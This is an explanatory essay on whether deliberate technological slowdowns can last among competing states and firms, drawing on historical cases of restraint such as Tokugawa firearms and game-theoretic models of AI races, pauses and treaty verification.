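# Whether a slowdown of technological progress can last in a competitive world, and the cases where slowing down has worked

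## The argument that a slowdown cannot last, and the reply from history

A technological slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast people develop a particular technology, or technology in general. People have attempted many. In the 1920s the great naval powers agreed to stop building battleships for a time, in the 1970s biologists paused some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, and since the late 1980s governments have phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Writers on technology commonly argue that such efforts fail in the long run because states and firms compete, and those that carry on or cut corners gain an advantage over those that hold back. Other writers answer with long lists of technologies that people could have built, often at a profit, but never did, or built much later than they could have.

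Stagnation is a state in which technological progress has stopped or nearly stopped, whether or not anyone chose it. Restraint means holding back from developing, spreading or using a particular technology that one could pursue, so a country that cannot make a bomb is not showing restraint by not having one. Defection means continuing, or secretly resuming, what others have agreed or chosen to hold back from. A slowdown is stable if it persists because no actor able to end it would gain by doing so, given how the others would respond. An agreement that has lasted for decades is not necessarily stable, since it may have lasted only because nobody with the power to break it has had a reason to try.

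People can restrain the frontier (the most advanced capability anyone has), the spread of a technology (the number of actors who have it) or its use. States have restrained the spread and use of nuclear weapons far more than the frontier. Most states that could build such weapons have none, and no state has exploded one in war since 1945, yet the United States and the Soviet Union spent decades building better ones. "Slowing down" can also refer to different kinds of change. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, uses the phrase for a general loss of speed, as when funding falls, for a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, and for a halt in some category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety. The last two may leave technology as a whole advancing as fast as before.

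### Why a slowdown should collapse

Set out in steps, the argument against lasting slowdowns runs like this:

1. New technology gives military or economic advantage to those who have it.
2. Several actors (states, firms, laboratories) decide independently whether to pursue it, and none can command the rest.
3. When the others hold back, an actor that carries on, or that saves time by cutting corners, gains on them.
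4. Those who fall behind either lose out to the defector or follow it.
5. So a general slowdown ends, unless something blocks defection.

The argument depends heavily on conditions that its short version leaves out. The technology has to give an advantage over rivals, and fairly soon. One that benefits everybody equally, or only after a century, gives little reason to abandon a slowdown. A defector also gains only if the others fail to respond in time. If they can see the defection and respond, holding back may be the best policy for each competitor. Formal models of rivalry make this possibility precise.

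The best-known statement of where continued technological development leads is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. In a footnote, Bostrom compares research effort to sand poured into a large box. Where the sand is poured determines where the piles rise first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues.

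Bostrom argues that general advances in instruments and understanding make a neglected technology steadily easier to develop, until "even a tiny effort will succeed." This argument does not depend on rivalry. If it is right, a prohibition has to hold against weaker and weaker defectors over time, because a small group can eventually carry out a project that once needed a great power's budget.

Bostrom gives no dates in his conjecture, and he allows that a different allocation of research money would bring some capabilities sooner than others. The conjecture also doesn't imply that a capability will be used once it is obtained. Bostrom names two ways in which it could be false: some capability might stay out of reach however long people worked on it, or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even while research in general continued. Permanent, successful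 restraint would be an example of the second. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture* extends the claim from important and basic capabilities, as Bostrom has it, to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow.

The proviso allows that development efforts might cease. Bostrom discusses this possibility as a "plateau", a future in which technology levels off for good, near the present level or somewhat above it, before the human condition changes fundamentally. Bostrom finds no physical law that would produce a plateau and doubts that difficulty alone would. That leaves a decision to stop, which Bostrom thinks faces four problems. Unwillingness to continue would have to grow strong enough to overcome what looks like an inexorable process. The decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement. It would have to last for tens of thousands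 of years and beyond. And whatever kept it in place, such as worldwide surveillance or drugs and devices that alter people's motives, might transform the human condition, in which case there would be no plateau.

These are strong objections to permanent stagnation, but they are much weaker against a slowdown of twenty or fifty years. Such a slowdown doesn't require everyone to be unwilling to develop the technology, or a guarantee that no one will resume development thousands of years from now. Grace criticizes the habit of reasoning that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". The criticism is fair, and it also applies to other technologies. Taken strictly, Bostrom's conjecture is compatible with delays of any finite length.

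The claim that slowdowns soon collapse needs more than the conjecture; it also needs an account of where the pressure comes from. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offered one in military-economic adaptationism, the theory that military and economic competition hold societies to a narrow range of technological paths. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Dafoe cited an old saying that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it, and replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his account, any group may ignore a new technology at first, but once another group gains an advantage from it, the others must eventually adopt it or lose their resources to the fitter group.

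Dafoe meant this to resolve a disagreement among scholars. Those who study the engineers and officials behind particular inventions mostly find choice and accident, while those who study centuries find steady trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe argues that wars are common across centuries but rare in any given year, so scholars who study a short period seldom see the effects of competition. He adds that people adapt before competition harms them, much as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. One of his examples, from the historian Thomas Hughes, is British electricity supply. Small local power stations suited British ideas of local democracy, and they persisted until their cost became excessive under the pressure of war, when the country turned to a national grid.

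Dafoe acknowledges a weakness in the theory. If people mostly respond to a threat they have internalised, an observer can equally well attribute their behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness, because the evidence will look much the same. The theory is also vague about how long a doomed policy can last. In Dafoe's main case, Tokugawa Japan turned away from firearms for some two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. Dafoe also grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although warnings about losing ground to an adversary still carry weight in a country's politics.

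Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the most sweeping recent version of the argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the conclusion that automation is inevitable. Part of their evidence is simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Such cases do suggest that no single inventor is indispensable, so one person's abstention changes little. They are weaker evidence about what happens when inventors abstain together, because Hall and Héroult were both trying to find the process.

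Barnett and colleagues' examples of failed controls are more relevant. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but did not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. In each case the authorities tried to limit the spread or use of something that others could copy and badly wanted. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people can delay or regulate a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages, but cannot forgo it. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to their essay, rejects total determinism and argues that people can still influence which technologies come first.

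### The technologies that nobody built

The fullest reply from history is the work of Matthijs Maas, who has studied AI governance at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, Maas defines restraint strictly, as a decision to withhold indefinitely from developing a technology or at least from deploying it. The historical survey in the essay casts a wider net. It begins with technologies that arrived decades or centuries late, for six kinds of reason:

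| Apparent cause of delay | Example in Maas's survey |
|---|---|
| Nobody saw an easy improvement | The flying shuttle reached weaving in 1733, after five thousand years of looms |
| Inventors and investors misread the law | For centuries the English neglected mechanised sawmills, in the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them |
| Local taste | American drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine than electric ones, and better for touring |
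| Government policy | The Tokugawa restrictions on firearms |
| Political or bureaucratic infighting | Delays to India's nuclear weapons programme and to early Soviet long-range missiles |
| Earlier technical choices | Early attention and funding went to symbolic AI, which may have held back neural networks by decades |

Maas then lists projects that governments considered or started and later dropped. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima weapon, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early counterpart of the internet. States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned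 most of them.

These cases are not equally good evidence that a society can recognise a danger and stop. The flying shuttle and the sawmills do not show this, because nobody had thought of the shuttle and people wrongly believed the sawmills were illegal. Their delays show instead that a useful technology can go unused for a very long time among people who compete with one another, which counts against the view that competition quickly finds and exploits every advantage. The cancelled weapons are better evidence of restraint, because somebody had the idea and at least some of the means, and decided not to go ahead.

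Grace's narrower list covers technologies of substantial economic value where concern for safety or ethics seems to have made research or uptake much slower than it could have been. It includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), the development of recreational drugs, and much medical research. For instance, the American drug regulator barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace puts particular weight on the cloning and genetic modification of humans. Hardly any country pursues either, even though they might make a country more competitive and there is no explicit agreement among countries to abstain.

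Grace adds a case in which nobody was trying to slow anything down. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but no one made a serious effort to turn the observation into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology "in the face of economic forces that are feebler than commonly thought". Because nobody chose the eleven-year delay, penicillin supports her claim about economic forces but not her claim about choice.

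### What the lists can and cannot establish

The usual objection is that many of these technologies did not work or were not profitable, so the people who dropped them were following their interests rather than showing restraint. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on Maas's essay, found the masculinity explanation for electric cars deeply implausible and pointed to batteries, whose average energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Dafoe similarly suspects that early investment in a different path would often have made little difference, because costs and benefits decided the matter. The objection seems right for electric cars, or at least nobody has shown that taste mattered more than range and price. Grace raises the same worry about her own list when she wonders whether nuclear, biological and chemical weapons "just aren't useful".

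Barnett and colleagues argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity do much the same job at a similar price. Human cloning, they add, would take decades or centuries to yield a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They think the true test is a technology with unique and irreplaceable capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries developed and kept stockpiling despite international efforts. Yet Maas finds dozens of nuclear weapons programmes, most of them abandoned. The two observations are compatible, because states did fairly well at limiting how many of them had nuclear weapons even though they failed to keep the weapons out of the world.

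Maas replies to the sceptics that hindsight misleads. People remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control, but machines that nobody built are barely recorded, if at all, so a survey of documented cases probably undercounts abandoned technologies. When people do come across an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it was never viable and that its sponsors would have raced to build it if they had seen a chance. According to Maas, the reasons varied. Some sponsors did judge the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In other cases, political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling was decisive. Maas finds that only "in a few cases" does the restraint seem to have reflected genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

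Maas has elsewhere put the collection at about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need investigation. This count cannot give a success rate, because nobody knows how many technologies people might have restrained and did not. If the clear cases of principled restraint are few, the survey shows that such restraint is possible but not that it is common. In the past, single actors found restraint easier when developing a working product would be slow and uncertain with no profit along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. Maas thinks these conditions are weak or absent in AI.

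Abandoned projects leave few records, but so do secret violations. A restraint that looks intact from outside may conceal a programme like the Soviet Union's work on biological weapons. It is also hard to judge which records count. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas warns against setting aside inconvenient cases, such as those from premodern societies, until the theory that all societies converge on the same technologies becomes impossible to refute. This is a good warning for critics of the lists. If they dismiss every abandoned technology by saying that people would have built it had it offered much advantage, no evidence could count against the instability argument. Enthusiasts for restraint risk the opposite mistake when they treat every failed product as a wise decision.

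AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to address this difficulty with a stricter test. A case counts if some actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have fallen directly on that actor. This excludes products that did not sell and weapons that frightened their own makers, and it makes the list much shorter. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases (geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers) and a larger number of plausible cases that AI Impacts has not examined, including airships, fracking and the genetic engineering of humans.

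Even these three cases are open to doubt. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, for perhaps a thousandth of that in costs. Infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. But it is unclear who would have profited. Pfizer and Moderna would not obviously have earned more by selling the same vaccines sooner, and much of the benefit of a cooler planet goes to people who did not pay for it. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. It matters because the instability argument depends on what a defector gains relative to rivals, and a technology can be worth trillions to the world while giving a defector very little advantage over them.

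Adding more names to the lists will not settle the dispute. Individual cases can, if one puts the same four questions to each:

1. What did people slow: the frontier, the spread of the technology, or its use?
2. What did a defector stand to gain, and how soon, as the parties judged it at the time?
3. How long did the restraint hold?
4. Why did it hold, or why did it end?

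## When rivals can hold each other to restraint

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a competitor would gain by breaking a slowdown. In the simplest case, two competitors each choose once.

### Two kinds of rivalry

Suppose A and B each decide whether to hold back or race. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

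| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If rival B holds back, rival A gets a payoff of 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who expect slowdowns to collapse usually have it in mind.

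Now suppose the technology is so dangerous that racing alone brings only 2.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should still race if B races, but if B holds back, A now does best by holding back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Both sides holding back and both sides racing are equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing only its own choice. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. An agreement in a stag hunt has to reassure each side that the other will hold back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it also has to make defecting worse for the side that does it.

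*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how much danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Let W be the value of being first to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), D the harm if the winner loses control of it, and p the chance of that happening. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. A lone builder expects (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative once p exceeds W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent, and if D is 99 times W, when it passes 1 per cent.

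The harm of losing the race does not affect this threshold, because a side suffers it only if its rival builds, but it does affect how sure each side must be that the other will hold back before holding back itself makes sense. The ratio of D to W is also disputable. One reader replied that a leader who hopes the technology will save them from dying of old age may value winning very highly. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about a race between states, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would also raise the risk of great-power war and loss of control.

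Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply this reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban. In their model, two states choose once between pausing and racing. A racing state gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of a loss of control that ruins both. A pausing state may still win, and does so safely. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. A further quantity, σ, measures uncertainty, and when it is low a little extra speed nearly settles the race. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds for the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win:

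| | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | above 0.8 | above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | above 0.8 | above 5.9 |

The states are in a stag hunt when the cost lies between a row's two thresholds, and they race when it lies below both. A moratorium is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or there is more uncertainty. If one state is ahead, the other has more to gain from haste, and in some cases the leader pauses while the laggard races.

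One of the two states always wins in Roussel and colleagues' formulas, so their result concerns uncertainty about who will win, although they describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The 15 per cent is their reading of expert surveys, and nobody has measured how governments weigh a loss of control against supremacy. Each state moves only once in the model, so neither can detect a defection and respond to it.

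### How many rivals there are, and what they know

The oldest of these AI models also has a single move, but it allows for more than two competitors. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds another team's success, and at e = 1 it minds this as much as a disaster.

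If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than losing. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and it rises with µ because skill then counts for more than corner-cutting.

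Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for two other states of knowledge as well. With e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows all capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities does harm because teams can see when cutting corners would help. A weak team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader who can see a close rival. But if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race slightly safer, since only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many. And when enmity and the importance of skill (µ) are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

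This result is weaker evidence against verification, which means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it, than it seems. The teams in this model choose their safety levels once, so they can use what they learn about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. In a rivalry that lasts, the main use of such information is to reward restraint or punish its absence, which these teams have no chance to do.

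### Answering a defection

Suppose the rivals play the prisoner's dilemma over and over. In each period a side gets c if both hold back, d if both race, and t if it races while the other, unaware, holds back. Each side values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now. Both hold back until one finds the other racing, and from then on both race for good. A defector whose rival finds out after L periods collects t for L periods and d ever after. Holding back is at least as good if

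c/(1 − δ) ≥ t(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L d/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ^L ≥ (t − c)/(t − d).

On the right, t − c is what a defector gains per period while its rival is unaware, and t − d is the drop in its payoff when the rival responds. With t = 5, c = 3, d = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, the rival must detect defection within six periods to deter it. The total discounted payoff is 30 from permanent restraint, 28.7 from defection detected after six periods, and 30.9 from defection detected after seven.

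L has to include both the time a side takes to find out that its rival is racing and the time it takes to respond. The threat to race is believable here because a side does better to race if its rival is racing. However, racing from the start is still an equilibrium, so meeting the condition makes lasting restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The condition also assumes that the defector's payoff falls to d once the rival responds. Suppose instead that a lead of four periods wins the contest outright, and that the winner keeps receiving 5 per period whatever anyone does. Detecting the defection after six periods then achieves nothing. The defector's total is 50, against 30 for restraint, and greater patience does not make restraint more attractive, because t is larger than c in every period. The rival has to respond within its response window, the time before a secret advance becomes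 decisive.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to AI treaties on the grounds that being months behind could mean being behind permanently, so "breakout" from any agreement would be too easy. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reprints and disputes this passage. Whether he is right depends on how quickly a lead becomes decisive and how quickly rivals can detect it, and the payoff tables include neither.

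### Keeping pace with safety

Calls for an AI slowdown in 2026 prompted the economists Fudenberg and Koh to ask, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm picks a speed at every moment, between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that level, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits has a hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

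Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other race up to the safety limit and then advance with it at speed g. If they are somewhat beyond the limit, they pause until it catches up, but if they are far beyond it, they race on because the wait would be too long and too dangerous. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses the best time to wait for it.

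Take two firms that start level at the safety limit, and let λ be the same at every point beyond it. If both pace, profits grow at rate g(α − β), and each firm's future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current profit. If both race, profits grow at the full α − β, but the danger acts as extra discounting, so the multiple is 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when

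λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

This is not enough for an equilibrium, because each firm controls only its own choice. If its rival kept pacing no matter what, a firm that raced would earn 1/(r − α + gβ + λ). That is more than it would earn by pacing whenever λ is below (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, r = 3 and λ = 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.40, racing together 0.34, and racing while the rival keeps pacing 0.42. These payoffs have the pattern of a prisoner's dilemma, and pacing survives only because the rival would respond to racing.

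Fudenberg and Koh prove that when firms see each other's capabilities at once, the response is strong enough. In the equilibria where firms react only to current capabilities and the safety limit, there are three regions:

| Hazard rate | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing from a level start |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
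| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing by both at all times |

With the numbers above, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Greater danger favours restraint, and so does faster progress in safety, because it lowers both boundaries. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) likewise finds that adding shared, accumulating risks to a model of a race could create conditions for cooperation.

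The result depends on the assumptions that there are two firms, that safety knowledge advances at the same speed whatever they do, and that a disaster costs each firm only its own profits. If the firms also cared about harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. The result depends most on how soon each firm can see the other's progress. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a rival sees new capabilities only after a lag. Below the lower boundary pacing is still impossible, above the upper one it survives any lag, and between the two it survives only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. A firm that races unseen for longer builds up a lead that its rival cannot erase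 by racing in turn. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by admitting outside evaluators.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), published two months earlier, contains a warning about such remedies. In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and danger comes only from advancing the technology. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. If they find out slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster, which is then certain. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Early stopping becomes an equilibrium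 again only when detection is faster still.

### A response window that shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, another economist, Gan (2026), examines how much time a rival would have under an AI pause between two countries. A leader can pause alone for a while before its rival catches up. In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. If speeds are otherwise steady, catch-up time divided by the original lead is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, where u is progress from the leader's ideas divided by progress from the follower's own research when the leader stops. A u of about 3.9 gives a ratio of 2.

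If both countries pause, the capability gap between them stays fixed, but their computing power keeps growing. In the scenario it doubles every six months, so a secret programme runs faster the later it starts. The follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to respond, even though its visible lead has not changed.

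Gan then asks whether inspection can make up for this. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma: 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a secret advance that goes unanswered, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. A country that advances secretly gets 1.0 if the other finds out in time and 3.2 if not. Restraint is therefore at least as good as advancing secretly if the chance of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. This is the same fraction as before, (t − c)/(t − d), used here as a probability.

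Inspectors who would uncover a violation at an average rate of m per month do so within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw), so a shorter window calls for more inspection. Each country pays 27m for it and gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. At that rate it takes 6.89 months to reach a 32 per cent chance of detection. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. Changing one input at a time moves the date a long way:

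| Change to Gan's scenario | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The model's range ends at 31.8. After that date, the 36-month pause would end on schedule before a secret programme could catch up.

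Gan chose the inputs behind these dates for illustration, and the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The window shrinks because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so freezing computing power too would keep it open. Gan also treats being overtaken while frozen as a decisive loss, but in the scenario a leader that waits out the whole pause and then restarts still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. The follower's secret advance is therefore not decisive if only finishing first matters.

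Greater danger can undermine restraint here, because a threat to race deters nobody if carrying it out would be ruinous for the country that makes it. Gan's payoffs imply milder risks than the rest of the scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. With that figure, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than answer a defection by racing, so its threat is not credible and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, danger helps restraint.

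### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan counts monitoring as an expense, while the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the information inspectors gain. In their model, one state may arm and another may monitor it, and the monitoring state can respond to arming with war or an arms build-up of its own. An agreement works only if monitoring reveals enough to deter the first state from arming secretly, but not so much that the other state would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons, for example, may also learn how to attack it. If the monitored state's security falls quickly as openness rises, no level of openness meets both requirements.

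Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict a deal is always possible, even if one state could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and the other could respond only slowly. This seems to contradict the argument about decisive leads. They reason that, with perfect monitoring, the slow state is no worse off if its rival defects than it would have been without a deal, because the rival would have armed anyway. That reasoning fits a state that gives up nothing by making the deal, but it is less reassuring for a country that has halted its own programme and would have to restart it from behind, although they report similar results when both sides can arm.

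The severity of the conflict depends on what the parties want to limit and who has to admit inspectors. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for bombs, covers a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. If the ban covered only turning the material into weapons, inspectors might have to visit many military bases. Inspections reveal far more about a secretive state whose army runs the plants than about a state with a free press and civilian-run plants.

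Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and the remaining doubt contributed to the 2003 war. The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended.

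The paper finds the same conflict between transparency and security in the arms rivalries between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share makes the conflict important but does not prove that it caused every failure to agree. Most of the superpowers' Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

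## Japan's firearms, and what rivalry does to the adoption of technology

Maas cites Tokugawa Japan as a case of government policy delaying a technology, while Dafoe, on the other side of the argument, cites it as evidence that military competition eventually overcomes such delays. Both assume that the Japanese turned away from guns, which historians of Japan dispute.

Japan's rapid adoption of guns is not in dispute. In 1543 a storm drove a ship carrying Portuguese traders to the island of Tanegashima. The island's lord bought two matchlock muskets and told a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese transport and tourism ministry. Within two years, smiths in several towns were making copies. Regional lords, who were fighting a long civil war, ordered guns by the hundred. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, gunners made up about 30 per cent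 of its army. In the campaign of 1600, one northern lord's force of some 2,700 soldiers included 1,200 gunners.

Tokugawa Ieyasu won that campaign and founded a military government, the shogunate, which ruled from Edo (now Tokyo) until 1868. From 1607 the shogunate tried to confine gun-making to the town of Nagahama, where smiths could sell nothing without reporting to Edo. It later paid them a stipend whether they made guns or not, so that they wouldn't be tempted to sell some on the side. In the 1630s it cut foreign trade down to a few closely watched partners. The shogunate also required lords to spend long periods in Edo with a costly retinue and to keep their wives and heirs there, in effect as hostages. The port of Sakai went on making guns too, but its output fell from 3,883 in 1653 to at most 500 a year by about 1700. Japanese gunners still relied on matchlocks in the early nineteenth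 century, long after European armies had switched to flintlocks.

### Whether Japan gave up the gun

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the story famous with *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In Perrin's account, the gun had beaten the sword by 1575, the Japanese gave it up after 1637, and they took it up again only when Commodore Perry's American squadron arrived in 1853. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin also thought the episode proved that people can live prosperous and civilised lives without economic growth. In an otherwise friendly review, *A Giant Step Back*, Watt (1979) could not see how it proved this.

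Japanese historians have been much harsher on Perrin. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, collects their objections, beginning with the "sword hunt" of 1588, which writers often treat as the first step in disarming the country. Its first article ordered villagers to hand over firearms along with swords, bows and spears, but the second mentioned only swords and short swords, and the main purpose was to distinguish warriors from villagers by who could wear a blade. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for driving boar and deer off their crops. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, they had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. Better counting may explain some of the rise, but it came during the years when Perrin says the country was abandoning guns. One estimate for the whole country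 is 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation during the Tokugawa period.

Guns continued to spread and to be used peacefully, but their use in war and their improvement largely stopped. It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, because the wars stopped as well. Ieyasu defeated his last domestic enemies in 1615, and after the Shimabara uprising of 1637–8 Japan had no serious civil conflict for two centuries. Output at Sakai peaked around 1650, more than forty years after the first controls, which suggests that a lack of orders reduced production at least as much as the rules did. But the shogunate would probably not have paid smiths to sit idle if it had believed that nobody else wanted their guns.

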